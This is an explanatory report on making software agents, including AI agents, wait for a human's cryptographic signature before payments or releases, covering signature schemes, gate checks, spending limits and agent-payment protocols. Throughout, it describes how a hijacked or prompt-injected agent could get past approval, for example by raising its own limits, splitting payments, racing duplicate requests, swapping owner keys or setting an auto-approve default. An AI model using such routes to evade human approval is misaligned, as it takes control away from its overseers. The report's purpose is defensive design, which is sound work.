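# Requiring a human signature before software acts: threshold signatures and two-party approval

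## What a required human signature is

A required human signature is a control on software that acts on its own. The software can propose an action, such as sending a payment or publishing a new version of a program, but the action runs only if a particular person has approved that exact action with a cryptographic key that the software does not hold. The software is called the *agent*, and the person is the *approver*. The agent may be an AI system built on a language model or an ordinary script, and the control works the same way for both. The *gate* checks the signatures and carries out the action. Only the gate holds the credentials needed to do so, such as the login for the bank or the release server.

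Requiring a human signature makes most sense where a mistake can't be undone. Payments on a public blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, are the clearest example. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that finalized transactions there can't be reversed, and that whoever holds an account's private key controls what is in the account. An agent that holds the key by itself can therefore spend the account's funds without anyone's approval.

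The rest of this report uses one example. A company has an agent that pays 200 supplier invoices a day. One finance officer approves payments, and a second officer stands in when she is away. One payment in 20, or ten a day, is above $5,000.

### Two keys for one lock

The principle behind the scheme predates AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight design principles for protecting computers. One of these, *separation of privilege*, is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that opens with a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with seeing, in 1973, that this applied to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, different people, programs or organizations can be responsible for the two keys and keep them in different places, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust"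 is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

Banks apply the same rule to staff. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a 2015 chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes *dual control*. Two people hold separate keys, or separate halves of a combination, and both must act before a vault opens. If each person guards their key or half, only collusion can defeat the control. The manual also applies the idea to software. A teller may open a dormant account for a customer, but the program holds the transaction until a second person authorizes it. The invoice scheme is similar, except that one of the two parties is a program.

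### Keys, hashes and signatures

The idea of a digital signature goes back to a 1976 paper by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Each signer has a *key pair*, two mathematically related values. The signer keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone may have the *public key* and use it to check those signatures. Working out the private key from the public key must take more computation than anyone can do in practice.

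Most methods sign a short *digest* of the data rather than the data itself. A *hash function* computes the digest by turning an input of any length into an output of fixed length. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, gives two properties the function must have. It must be infeasible to find an input that produces a digest fixed in advance, and infeasible to find two different inputs with the same digest. Without the second property, an agent might be able to write two payment records with the same digest, show the officer the harmless one, and attach her signature to the other.

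RSA, one of the three methods the standard approves, is simple enough to try with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the digest of a payment record is 5.

- **Signing.** The signer raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. That remainder is the signature.
- **Checking.** Anyone with the public key raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5. It matches the digest, so the signature is valid.

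If somebody changes the amount on the record after signing, the digest changes too, say to 6, and the check fails. The toy key is worthless as a secret, since 33 is 3 × 11 and the private key follows from those two factors. Real RSA keys use a number hundreds of digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor with today's computers. (A large quantum computer would change that, and NIST warns that it does not expect the methods in this standard to withstand one.)

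### What "unforgeable" promises

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gave "unforgeable" an exact meaning for digital signatures. The attacker knows the public key and can ask the real signer to sign any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the ones before. He succeeds if he then produces a valid signature on any message the signer never signed, even gibberish. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of succeeding.

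These rules describe how an agent and its approver normally work, though they may look too generous to the attacker. The agent writes the records, the officer signs them, and the agent may well see every signature that comes back. If a signature scheme meets the definition, even a year of genuine approvals won't help a hijacked agent forge the next one.

The toy version of RSA fails the test. The signature on 5 was 14, and the signature on 4 is 16. Their product is 224, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. That is a valid signature on 20, because 26 cubed is 17,576, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 33. So an agent with approval for 4 and 5 could forge approval for 20 by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues list this weakness of plain RSA, in which the product of two signatures is a signature on the product of the messages. Practical versions of RSA sign a hash in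 a special format rather than the message itself, so multiplying two valid values almost never gives a third.

The guarantee against forgery assumes that the private key has stayed private, and it covers only signatures that the signer did not make. Goldwasser and colleagues write that getting a genuine signature from the real signer is no more a forgery than passing around a genuine handwritten one. An agent that misleads the officer into signing a bad payment has not forged a signature, so the mathematics offers no protection against it.

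### One payment in five steps

Suppose an invoice for $7,200 arrives from a supplier.

1. The agent writes an *action record*, the exact machine-readable description of this one payment (payee, account, amount and some further fields), and signs it with its own private key.
2. The record goes to the officer's *approval device*, for example her phone, which shows her what she is about to approve.
3. She approves, and the device signs the record's digest with her private key. If she declines or does nothing, no second signature exists and the money stays where it is.
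4. The gate computes the digest afresh from the record in front of it. It checks the agent's signature against the agent's public key and the officer's signature against hers, and it refuses if either check fails.
5. The gate makes the payment that the record describes, and no other.

The officer's signature provides most of the protection. The agent also signs so that the gate can tell its proposals from anybody else's, and so that there is evidence of which program asked for what. According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), one recurring failure of present-day agents is that they use their owner's passwords and access tokens, so the bank or code host at the other end cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

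Ganesan's design follows the five steps fairly closely. A separate program keeps the agent's key in secure hardware, where the language model cannot reach it. When the agent tries to take a high-risk action, that program sends a summary to the approver's device. The approver signs with a passkey, a key pair that phones and computers use in place of passwords, and the signature covers the hash of that one request. The service that receives the request acts as the gate and checks both signatures before it grants access. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so the case for the design is still theoretical.

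*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) built something similar on the human side. Its gateway, which the agent cannot reach, turns the agent's request into a fixed description and draws the approval screen from it. The user's phone signs the description's digest, and the gateway executes only the description it has stored. Steps 2 to 5 therefore all refer to the same description, which simpler approval systems tend not to ensure.

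### Why an "Approve" button is weaker

Many agent programs already ask a person to click "Approve" before they act, for example before sending a payment. In the simplest version, the click sets a value inside the agent's own program, such as `approved = true`, and the next line reads that value and sends the payment. A bug can also set that value without a click, as can malicious code running in the same program or an agent that can edit its own settings. Anyone who controls the program can therefore approve the payment.

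This has happened with coding agents. Ganesan's collection of incidents includes a series of exploits from 2025 and 2026, in some of which a settings file inside the code repository bypassed the agent's prompts asking whether the user trusted it. Those prompts ran inside the agent they were supposed to restrain. Agents built on language models are especially exposed because they can treat text they read while working, such as an invoice from a stranger, as an instruction (*prompt injection*).

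Even when a person really does click to approve an action, the software may run something different. *Approve What, Exactly?* audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that launch agents and carry out their requests, and could measure how firmly an approval fixed the action in eight of them. In four of those eight, other code or a stored history could still change what ran after the person had approved.

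Under the signature scheme, an attacker who fully controls the invoice agent can write any record he likes, sign it with the agent's key, and set every value in the program to "approved". He still cannot produce the officer's signature, and the gate will not pay without it. This protection holds only if the gate runs somewhere the attacker has not reached and there is no other way to the money. If the bank password also sits in a file that the agent can read, the attacker can use it to bypass the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* also applies here, since it requires the system to check every access to every object.

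A good deal of the benefit probably comes from moving the decision out of the agent's reach, rather than from the cryptography. In its experiments, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that asking for approval on a second device added nothing measurable over a trusted confirmation on the same machine. The signature lets the gate check the approval directly, without relying on every program and network connection between the officer and the payment, and an auditor can repeat the check a year later. The gate itself must still be trusted, since whoever controls it can make payments without anyone's approval.

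### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows only that a certain private key was used to sign certain data. Concluding from this that the finance officer agreed to a payment takes several further steps, none of which is mathematical.

The company must register the officer's public key with the gate by a route that an impostor cannot use, because anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States (NIST's example). The officer must also be the only one who can use the private key. Even when both conditions hold, the officer's computer can display one document and sign another. Schneier (2000), writing in his newsletter Crypto-Gram, thought it a small step from a signature to the assumption that the signer had entered her key into the computer, but "a much larger step" to the assumption that she intended to sign that particular document.

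Requiring a physical touch on a hardware security key is useful because malicious software on the officer's laptop cannot press a button on her desk. The passkey standard also lets the device report, under its signature, that somebody was present and whether it verified who (by a fingerprint or a PIN, for example). But neither the touch nor the report proves that she intended to approve what she signed. The signature on an invoice that she studied for five minutes looks no different from the signature on one that she approved without reading, a habit known as *rubber-stamping*. Vendors sometimes overlook this limit. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, an opinion piece by a product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, claims that a touch yields "cryptographic proof of human intent".

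The scheme can also fail when everyone acts in good faith and no key has been stolen. Suppose a fraudster emails a convincing invoice in the name of a regular supplier but lists his own bank account. The agent reads it, writes the record and signs. The officer sees a name she knows and a plausible amount, and she signs too. Both signatures are valid. Two keys protect against a deception only if at least one holder would not fall for it, and the officer knows little about the payment beyond what the agent has put on her screen. To catch the fraud, she would need to compare the account number with one the company had on file before the invoice came.

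## Deciding which actions need a signature and whose

The company could ask its finance officer to sign all 200 payments a day, or only the ten above $5,000. If she has to sign all 200, she is unlikely to compare many account numbers, so the company has to choose which actions need her signature. That choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action, how much it could cost at worst, and how often it happens.

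### Sorting the actions

Algithami notes that an agent can repeat a mistaken query to a weather service but cannot undo a mistaken blockchain payment. Algithami also ranks agents by how much they can do, from reading data, through preparing transactions and carrying them out under delegated authority, to signing on their own. A human signature adds little at the reading and preparing stages, because nothing has left the account. Bank transfers fall between queries and blockchain payments, since a bank can sometimes recall a payment if the company notices the mistake quickly. A software release is hard to undo fully, because the publisher can withdraw the file but cannot remove it from computers that have already installed it.

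The size of the possible loss depends on what the agent controls before anyone can check its work. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, divide tasks on this basis. A customer who orders a slide deck risks only the fee, while a customer who hires a trading agent must give it control of her funds before she sees any result. They argue that a rational user will give an agent only low-stakes work if nobody can say in advance how much it could lose. They propose a kind of insurance as a remedy. A limit that the gate enforces also caps the loss.

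The amount on the action record can be a poor guide to the possible loss. Changing a supplier's account number moves no money, but it redirects every later payment meant for that supplier. A $4,000 invoice with a new account number probably deserves more attention than a $7,200 invoice with the usual one.

Frequency determines whether the company can afford to ask for a signature each time. Rare and dangerous actions are easy to decide, since a signature on each costs very little. When an action is both frequent and dangerous, it may help to make it easier to undo, for example by holding payments for a few hours so that somebody can cancel them. For the invoice company, the result might look like this:

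| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Largest loss | How often | Who must sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and prepare a record | Yes | None | 200 a day | Agent |
| Pay up to $5,000 to a known account | Sometimes | $5,000 per payment | 190 a day | Agent |
| Pay more than $5,000 to a known account | Sometimes | The amount of the payment | 10 a day | Agent and one officer |
| Add a payee or change an account number | Yes, until a payment goes there | All later payments to that payee | A few a week | Agent and one officer |
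| Change a limit, a registered key or a signing rule | Yes, until somebody uses the change | Everything in the account | A few a year | One officer and a director |

### Why one limit is not enough

The $5,000 limit alone does little against a hijacked agent. The agent can split a $100,000 theft into 20 payments of $5,000, none of which needs an officer's signature. The gate therefore also needs a cumulative limit on what the agent may pay in a given period without an officer's signature.

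Suppose the 190 smaller payments normally total about $150,000 a day. A cumulative limit of $200,000 in any 24 hours leaves room for a busy day and caps what a hijacked agent could take in a day without an officer's signature. The total loss still depends on how quickly somebody notices. If the company checks its bank statement once a week, the agent could take $1.4 million before anyone looks. Adding a weekly limit below that amount would reduce the possible loss. For actions that don't move money, such as deleting files or publishing releases, the gate can limit the number of actions instead.

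The gate should count spending over the last 24 hours. If the limit resets at midnight instead, an agent can spend $200,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $200,000 two minutes later. The gate must also handle requests that arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent $196,000 and submits two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. If the gate checks both before it records either, each appears to bring the total to $200,000, so it approves both and the agent spends $204,000. The gate can prevent this by reserving the amount of one payment before it checks the next.

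### Who may change the limits

None of these limits helps if the agent can raise them. If the $5,000 figure is in a settings file that the agent can edit, a hijacked agent can change it to $5 million and then pay without an officer's approval. Changing a limit should therefore require human signatures on a record of the old and new values. The same applies to everything else the gate uses: the list of known accounts, the officers' public keys, the exchange rates, and the clock for counting 24 hours.

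IPTF, a collection of design patterns for institutions on the Ethereum blockchain's website, describes a system for holding digital assets in which a *policy engine* checks each request against transaction limits, a list of permitted destinations and the required approvals. A compromised or badly configured policy engine can release signatures that break the rules, so IPTF recommends additional offline approvals for high-value transfers.

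Lowering a limit is different. One officer can safely do it alone, since the worst outcome is a delayed payment.

Anyone who can change the signing rule can in effect make any payment. If two officers who can't pay by themselves could change the rule, they could give themselves permission. The last row of the table therefore requires a signature from a director who takes no part in payments. That row leaves out the agent because a hijacked agent could otherwise block its own removal.

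### How a t-of-n rule can leave out the human

Many systems use a *t-of-n* signing rule, under which any *t* of the *n* registered keys are enough to approve an action, regardless of who holds them. If machines hold *a* of the keys, the rule guarantees only *t* − *a* human signatures, because all the machines might sign. If *a* is at least *t*, machines can approve an action without a human signature.

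If a 2-of-3 rule gives one key to the agent, one to a server that screens payments for fraud, and one to the officer, two parties must sign every payment. But t − a is 2 − 2 = 0, so the agent and the server can pay without the officer, even if she signs most payments. An attacker needs only to control the agent and find a bug that makes the server approve everything.

Raising t to 3 makes the officer's signature necessary, but then payments stop whenever she is away. If the company also registers the second officer's key, it can use a 3-of-4 rule. This rule guarantees at least 3 − 2 = 1 human signature and still works when either officer is absent.

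The number a should include every key that can sign without a person's decision, even if the key is assigned to a person. If the officer leaves her key on a server that signs automatically while she is on holiday, it is a machine key. In IPTF's example, a bank moves digital bonds under a 2-of-3 policy that covers its compliance, operations and treasury departments. A compliance officer approves the transfer on a dashboard, and two *signing nodes*, servers that each hold part of the private key, then sign it. If the nodes sign whatever the policy engine releases, every part of the key is under machine control. The formula then gives no guaranteed human signature, and the officer's approval counts only as long as the policy engine works correctly.

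### "The agent and either of two officers"

The invoice company wants payments above $5,000 to carry the agent's signature and that of either officer. A 2-of-3 rule with one key each for the agent and the two officers guarantees at least one human signature, because the agent can supply only one of the two required. But it also lets the two officers pay without the agent. Some companies will accept that, while others will want every payment to start from an invoice that the agent has processed, so that two dishonest officers can't make one up.

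A plain t-of-n rule cannot require the agent's key plus either officer's key. If the agent and one officer are enough, then t is at most 2, so the two officers are also enough without the agent. The company can instead give the keys different weights. The agent's key counts 2, each officer's key counts 1, and the gate requires a total of 3.

| Who signs | Total | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1 | No |
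| Agent alone | 2 | No |
| Both officers | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |
| Agent and one officer | 2 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Agent and both officers | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Yes |

Suppose the company hires a third officer and gives her key a weight of 1. The three officers together reach 3 and can pay without the agent. To restore the rule, the company must raise the agent's weight to 3 and the required total to 4. In general, with m officers, the agent needs a weight of m and the required total must be m + 1. The officers together reach only m, as does the agent alone, but the agent and any one officer reach m + 1.

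This mistake is easy to miss. If somebody registers the new key but forgets to change the weights, ordinary payments still go through, and nothing looks wrong until the three officers sign something together. It is safer for the gate to check separately for a valid signature from the agent and for at least one from the list of officers. The list can then grow without changing the rule. Software that counts all keys equally, as the blockchain wallet Safe does, needs an extra check to enforce this.

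If every large payment needs the agent's signature, then when the agent is out of service or its key is lost, nobody can make one until the agent is working again or an officer and the director change the rule.

### Signing limits in advance

An officer can also sign before there is any payment to approve. In a *standing mandate*, she signs a set of limits: which accounts the agent may pay, how much at a time, how much in total, until what date, and which agent key may use the mandate. The agent later signs each payment without the officer, and the gate checks both signatures and whether the payment falls within the limits. The 190 smaller payments a day can be handled this way, with an officer's signature authorizing them all in advance but no officer reviewing each one.

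A signature on a mandate shows much less than approval of a single payment. The mandate limits the damage but cannot detect a bad payment below its limit. Suppose a mandate allows payments under $5,000 to known accounts, and a supplier who normally charges $3,000 sends an inflated invoice for $4,500. An officer who saw the invoice might question it, but the gate pays because the account is known and the amount is below the limit.

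Mandates are also harder to take back. An officer who approves each payment separately can decline the next one, but her signature on a mandate remains mathematically valid after she changes her mind. The gate therefore needs to check an expiry date in the mandate, a list of withdrawn mandates, or preferably both.

### Payment protocols for agents in late 2026

The payments industry has been building both kinds of approval into its systems for AI shopping agents. The most detailed public design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) reports that a new version in April 2026 added payments with no human present.

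AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. The merchant checks the first, and the company supplying the payment details checks the second. If the user is present, she sees the final purchase on a *trusted surface*, a screen that a language model may not operate, and signs *closed* mandates for exactly that purchase. If she plans to be away, she signs *open* mandates, which contain constraints and the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates itself and presents both sets. The companies that receive them must check the constraints with deterministic code.

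With no human present, the user never signs the final purchase. How much this matters depends on how well the constraints express what she wanted. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. A constraint can set the price limit, but AP2 has no constraint for "close to the main stage." The only two it defines for goods are a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items, so somebody would have to list the acceptable tickets or define a new type of constraint. A merchant who can't verify a constraint can return an error and bring the user back to approve the final purchase herself rather than rely on her standing mandate.

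AP2 also has separate limits for each payment (the *amount range*) and for the total of repeated payments (the *budget*). The budget and the maximum number of payments are both optional. If a user allows payments of up to $200 at any time and sets neither, her mandate has no cumulative limit. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could make at most five payments of the full $200.

A budget works only if somebody keeps a running total, and the user can't do that by signing before the spending starts. A hijacked agent might show the same open mandate to two merchants at once. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to sign an overlapping purchase until it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The duty therefore falls on the agent, even though AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests that deterministic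 code could check each purchase before the agent's key signs it, which helps if the attacker controls only the language model.

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, is working on the same problem. Its draft framework of September 2026 proposes "Intent Services", where the companies involved in a payment could register and look up what a customer has authorized. EMVCo says cumulative budgets and recurring purchases may need a record that all these companies share. The draft was open for public comment until September 30, so it is a starting point for a specification rather than a working system.

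In AP2's "trusted agent provider" model, the company that supplies the agent shows the user the mandate, obtains her consent and signs with its own key. AP2 requires the provider to keep that key out of the agent's reach, but a merchant who receives the mandate has only the provider's assurance that a person agreed. If the agent then signs the purchase, both signatures come from keys that the user doesn't hold.

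Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work alongside AP2, adds a signed link to the user's identity. As agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent* describes it, the company that supplies the user's payment credential first signs a record containing the public key of the user's device. The device then signs either the final purchase or a set of constraints. According to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol, if the user has signed only constraints, the agent adds its own signature, and the authorization can last from 24 hours to 30 days. By contrast, AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and its sample mandates expire after an hour. In both schemes, the user does not sign the final purchase when the agent acts alone. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* announcement describes the scheme's use in the company's Agent Pay service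 as still to come.

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer authenticates herself and approves instructions such as the merchant and a maximum budget. The system then creates a token representing the main constraints. The agent chooses the purchase within those limits and can use the token to obtain a substitute for the customer's card number. American Express also plans to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail where the customer asked for something subjective, such as the "best" product. The framework had no live integrations when it was published.

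A common standard is still some way off. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. A separate working group deals with how users delegate actions to agents more generally. In September, Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* still described the protocols of Google, Mastercard and Visa as in development. A company that adopts one of these schemes now should expect details to change, and should check who keeps the running total and whose key represents the user.

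### What official rules require

Few official rules demand two approvals, and the two best-known examples both require two people, rather than a person and a program.

The first is control AC-3(2), "dual authorization", in NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. It requires a system to enforce dual authorization for whichever privileged commands or other actions the organization chooses. NIST's explanation refers to the approval of two authorized individuals, so an agent and one officer would not satisfy the control. NIST does not include it in the standard baselines for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, and a private company can ignore it unless a contract or regulator requires it.

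NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and considering the risk of delay where public safety may need an immediate response. If the invoice company had three officers to rotate, it could meet the control for its largest payments by requiring signatures from the agent and any two officers. It could give the agent a weight of 2 and each officer a weight of 1, and require a total of 4. The agent and one officer reach only 3, as do the three officers without the agent.

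The other example is Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers only remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a name. It doesn't apply to payments or software releases. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone using the system acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

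Article 14(5) doesn't require cryptographic signatures either. According to a recital to the Act, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

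## Checking separate signatures before the action runs

Once the company has decided who must sign a payment, the gate has to check that those people signed. Their separate signatures on one action record form a *multisignature*, whereas a *threshold signature* is a single signature that several holders of key shares produce together. The cryptography is standard, and most mistakes happen in the code around it.

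### The gate's checks

Suppose the $7,200 payment reaches the gate with two signatures attached. The gate should do four things:

1. Check that each signature is valid. The gate must take the public keys from its own list, because an attacker could send a valid signature along with a matching key of his own.
2. Check that the signers satisfy the signing rule. The gate looks up the rule for a payment of this size and counts different keys, not signatures. Otherwise the agent could sign twice and pass for two signers.
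3. Check that the record is unexpired and unused. The gate compares the expiry time with its own clock and looks up the *request number*, a number in the record that makes each approval good for one use only.
4. Run the action in the record. The gate builds the bank instruction from the signed record and ignores anything else the agent sent.

The gate must pay from the same copy of the record that it checked. If it fetches the record again from the agent's server before paying, the agent can change the account number in between. The gate should also repeat the checks just before it pays. If the officer signs at 4 p.m. and the gate holds the payment until morning, the record may have expired overnight, or the company may have withdrawn her key.

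A refusal should use up the record too. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposed format for evidence of human approval, makes an authorization permanently unusable once somebody has used or refused it. Without that rule, after one officer declined a payment, an agent could send the same record to the other officer. The agent can still write a new record for the same invoice, so the gate should also show the second officer any earlier refusal of that invoice. The proposal also bars whoever starts an action from approving it, which matters if officers can submit payments themselves.

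### Using an approval only once

A hijacked agent might send the approved $7,200 record twice within a few milliseconds. As with the cumulative limit, two copies of the gate program might both check before either has recorded anything, and the payee would then get $14,400 on one approval. To prevent this, the gate has to check and record the number in a single step. A database can do this with a column that allows no duplicates. Both programs try to insert the number, and the second attempt fails.

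Even with a single copy of the program, a crash can lose or repeat a payment. If the gate marks the record as used and crashes before paying, the approved payment never happens. If it pays first and crashes before marking the record, it finds the record unused when it restarts and pays again. Marking the record and running the action must therefore succeed or fail together.

Running the action and marking its record together is easy when both happen in one system. If the action changes a supplier's account number in the company's own database, a single database transaction can make the change and mark the record. A bank payment is harder because the company's database can't undo what the bank has done. The gate usually marks the record "in progress" and sends the request number with the payment, so that the bank can reject a second payment with the same number. After a crash, the gate uses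 that number to check the payment's status with the bank before doing anything else.

Some banks may not offer this. The gate should then mark the record first and leave any payment stuck "in progress" for a person to investigate. The officer can approve a missing payment again, but the company may not get a duplicate payment back.

### A smart contract as the gate

A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Safe's accounts are contracts that pay only when enough of their registered keys have signed. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* describes a 2-of-3 account with one key for the agent and one for each of two humans. The invoice company could use it as follows:

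1. The agent's software sets up the account, naming the agent and the two officers as owners and requiring two signatures.
2. For each payment, the agent builds a transaction, computes its hash and signs the hash.
3. The agent sends the transaction and its signature to Safe's Transaction Service, an online queue.
4. An officer sees the transaction in Safe's wallet app and adds her signature. Once there are enough signatures, she can execute it.
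5. The contract checks the signatures against its list of owners and makes the payment.

The queue is a convenience. An attacker who controlled it could hide a transaction from the officers but couldn't make the contract pay, because the contract checks the signatures itself. The contract also avoids the double payment described above, because it can use up the request number and send the money in one blockchain transaction.

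Safe also recommends 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 accounts. If the agent holds one key, a 3-of-5 account requires at least two human signatures and a 5-of-7 account at least four, compared with one for the 2-of-3 account. All three keep working if one key is lost, but collecting approvals can take minutes or hours.

In Safe's sample code, the agent creates the account with its own private key and supplies the owners' addresses. An attacker who has already hijacked the agent could substitute their own address for an officer's and would then control two of the three keys. The officers should read the owners and the threshold from the blockchain themselves before they put any money in.

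### A server that accepts passkeys

Most companies keep their money in a bank, so their gate will be a server. Passkeys are a convenient way for the officer to sign, because her phone or security key already supports them. When she logs in to a website, the site sends a fresh random value, called a *challenge*, and her passkey signs it. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the November 2026 design in which a separate program keeps the agent's key, has the passkey sign a hash of the proposed action and its context instead. An approval then works like this:

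1. The service that will receive the request sends a fresh challenge.
2. The program that holds the agent's key checks that the officer's standing mandate allows the action. It then puts the action, the challenge, the service's web address, the mandate's hash and a counter into one structure.
3. The officer's device shows her a summary of the action, and her passkey signs the structure's hash.
4. The service checks that the agent's key is registered and still in force, that the web address is its own, that nobody has used the challenge before, that the agent's signature is valid and that the counter has gone up.
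5. It then checks that the mandate is current and allows the action, that secure enough hardware protects the agent's key, and that the officer's signature covers this exact structure.
6. If everything passes, the service issues a short-lived access token that only the holder of the agent's key can use.

The web address comes from the live connection, and the language model can't choose it. An attacker who lures the agent to a fake bank site therefore can't use an approval collected there at the real site.

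The gate in the invoice example makes the payment itself, whereas the access token lets the agent make the request. If the token allowed any payment for the next five minutes, the agent could make several payments after the officer had approved only one. The service should therefore limit the token to the approved action and to one use. Ganesan's design uses an existing standard for describing permissions in detail, which could express the first limit.

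The counter may also cause trouble when requests arrive out of order. Suppose request 41 is waiting for the officer when the agent makes a routine request, number 42, to the same service. When request 41 arrives with her signature, its counter is lower than the last one the service received. Under Ganesan's rule, the service treats a counter that has not gone up as a sign that somebody has copied the agent's key, and revokes it. An agent that keeps working while a person decides would run into this often. The service could avoid it by keeping a list of open challenges and accepting them in any order.

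IBM describes a commercial version that it developed with Yubico and Auth0, an identity-management company. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether a person must approve it. If so, Auth0 sends a request to the approver's device through CIBA, a standard for obtaining approval on a separate device. The request includes details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the approver must also touch a YubiKey, a hardware security key.

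According to IBM, this proves that a specific person authorized the action. That depends on what the YubiKey signs, which IBM does not specify. If it signs a hash of the transfer, anyone with the public key can check the approval later. If it signs an ordinary login challenge, the signature proves only that the approver's key was present at the time, and only a server record links it to the $500,000 transfer. Anyone who controls that server could then record her approval under a different transfer. A company considering such a system should ask the vendor exactly which data the key signs.

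### Software releases that wait for a maintainer

Software publishers have a similar problem. npm, which GitHub owns, is the registry where JavaScript programmers download packages of code. Ganesan's collection of incidents includes Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. The tokens worked from any machine, and no person had to approve the new versions.

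npm now offers a way to hold a release until a person approves it, which became generally available in May 2026 according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The agent, or an automated build, uploads the finished package to a queue. A maintainer can download the file and inspect it, and then approves it with two-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity. Only then can anyone install it. Since September, the approval button has stayed disabled until npm has scanned the package for malware.

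The maintainer approves a finished file, so users install the same file she inspected. GitHub's approval step for automated jobs is weaker because the reviewer approves a job before it runs. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, an approved job proceeds and can access stored secrets, which might include a publishing password. If the job downloads a tool that somebody has tampered with, it can publish code that nobody reviewed. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a project can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one needs to approve. A project can also stop people from approving jobs they started themselves. Required reviewers are not available for private projects on GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans.

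npm's approval is not a signature on the file. The maintainer proves to npm that she is present, and npm records which package she approved. This is probably a reasonable trade, since users already rely on npm to send them the right file, but an outside auditor has to take npm's word for the approval.

npm's *Staged publishing*, the current instructions, contains two more details that matter if an agent does the uploading. Uploading needs no second factor, and if the package is new, npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder under its name. A hijacked agent could therefore claim package names without anyone's approval. npm is also gradually introducing batch approval, in which a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages with one two-factor check. If one of them fails, npm still publishes the others and doesn't roll them back. A maintainer whose packages depend on one another could end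 up with half a release.

### When nobody answers

In the designs so far, nothing happens if the officer doesn't respond. In *counter-sign*, a protocol proposed in July (Kumaresan, 2026), the request sets a default outcome that applies if time runs out. The agent signs this request, called an *Intent*, which also contains the action, a summary, the permitted approvers, the number who must approve and the time limit. Each approver returns a signed decision to approve or reject. Whoever is about to carry out the action verifies the agent's signature, checks each approver's signature against a registry of keys, and applies the rule on how many must approve, or the default if the time limit has passed.

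In one of Kumaresan's examples, an agent asks a financial controller to approve a vendor payout within 600 seconds. The controller doesn't answer. The default is "reject", so the payout never runs, and the service that relays the messages signs a receipt recording the timeout. A gate that refuses by default would also have blocked the payout, but the receipt lets an auditor tell a request that lapsed from one the controller turned down.

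The agent writes the default, which is a weakness. Both of the draft's worked examples use "reject". If a gate also accepted "approve", a hijacked agent could request a $100,000 payment with a one-second time limit and have it approved automatically. A dishonest message service could also get an honest agent's request approved by never delivering it. Kumaresan argues that withholding a request is safe because it can only trigger the signed default, but it is safe only if that default is "reject". Automatic approval would also contradict the draft's principle that an agent may propose an action but must not be able to authorize it.

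The gate should therefore treat a missing response as a refusal, whatever the Intent contains. It should also use its own signing rule to determine who can approve and how many must sign, since the agent writes those fields of the Intent too.

The draft has another gap for companies that require only one approval. Its main guarantee, that the message service can't forge approvals, applies when at least two people must approve. If only one must, the draft also allows a "vouched" approver, who has no key, so the service confirms her decision for her. An attacker who controls the service can then invent her approval. The invoice company needs one officer per payment, so it should accept only approvals the officer signed with her own key.

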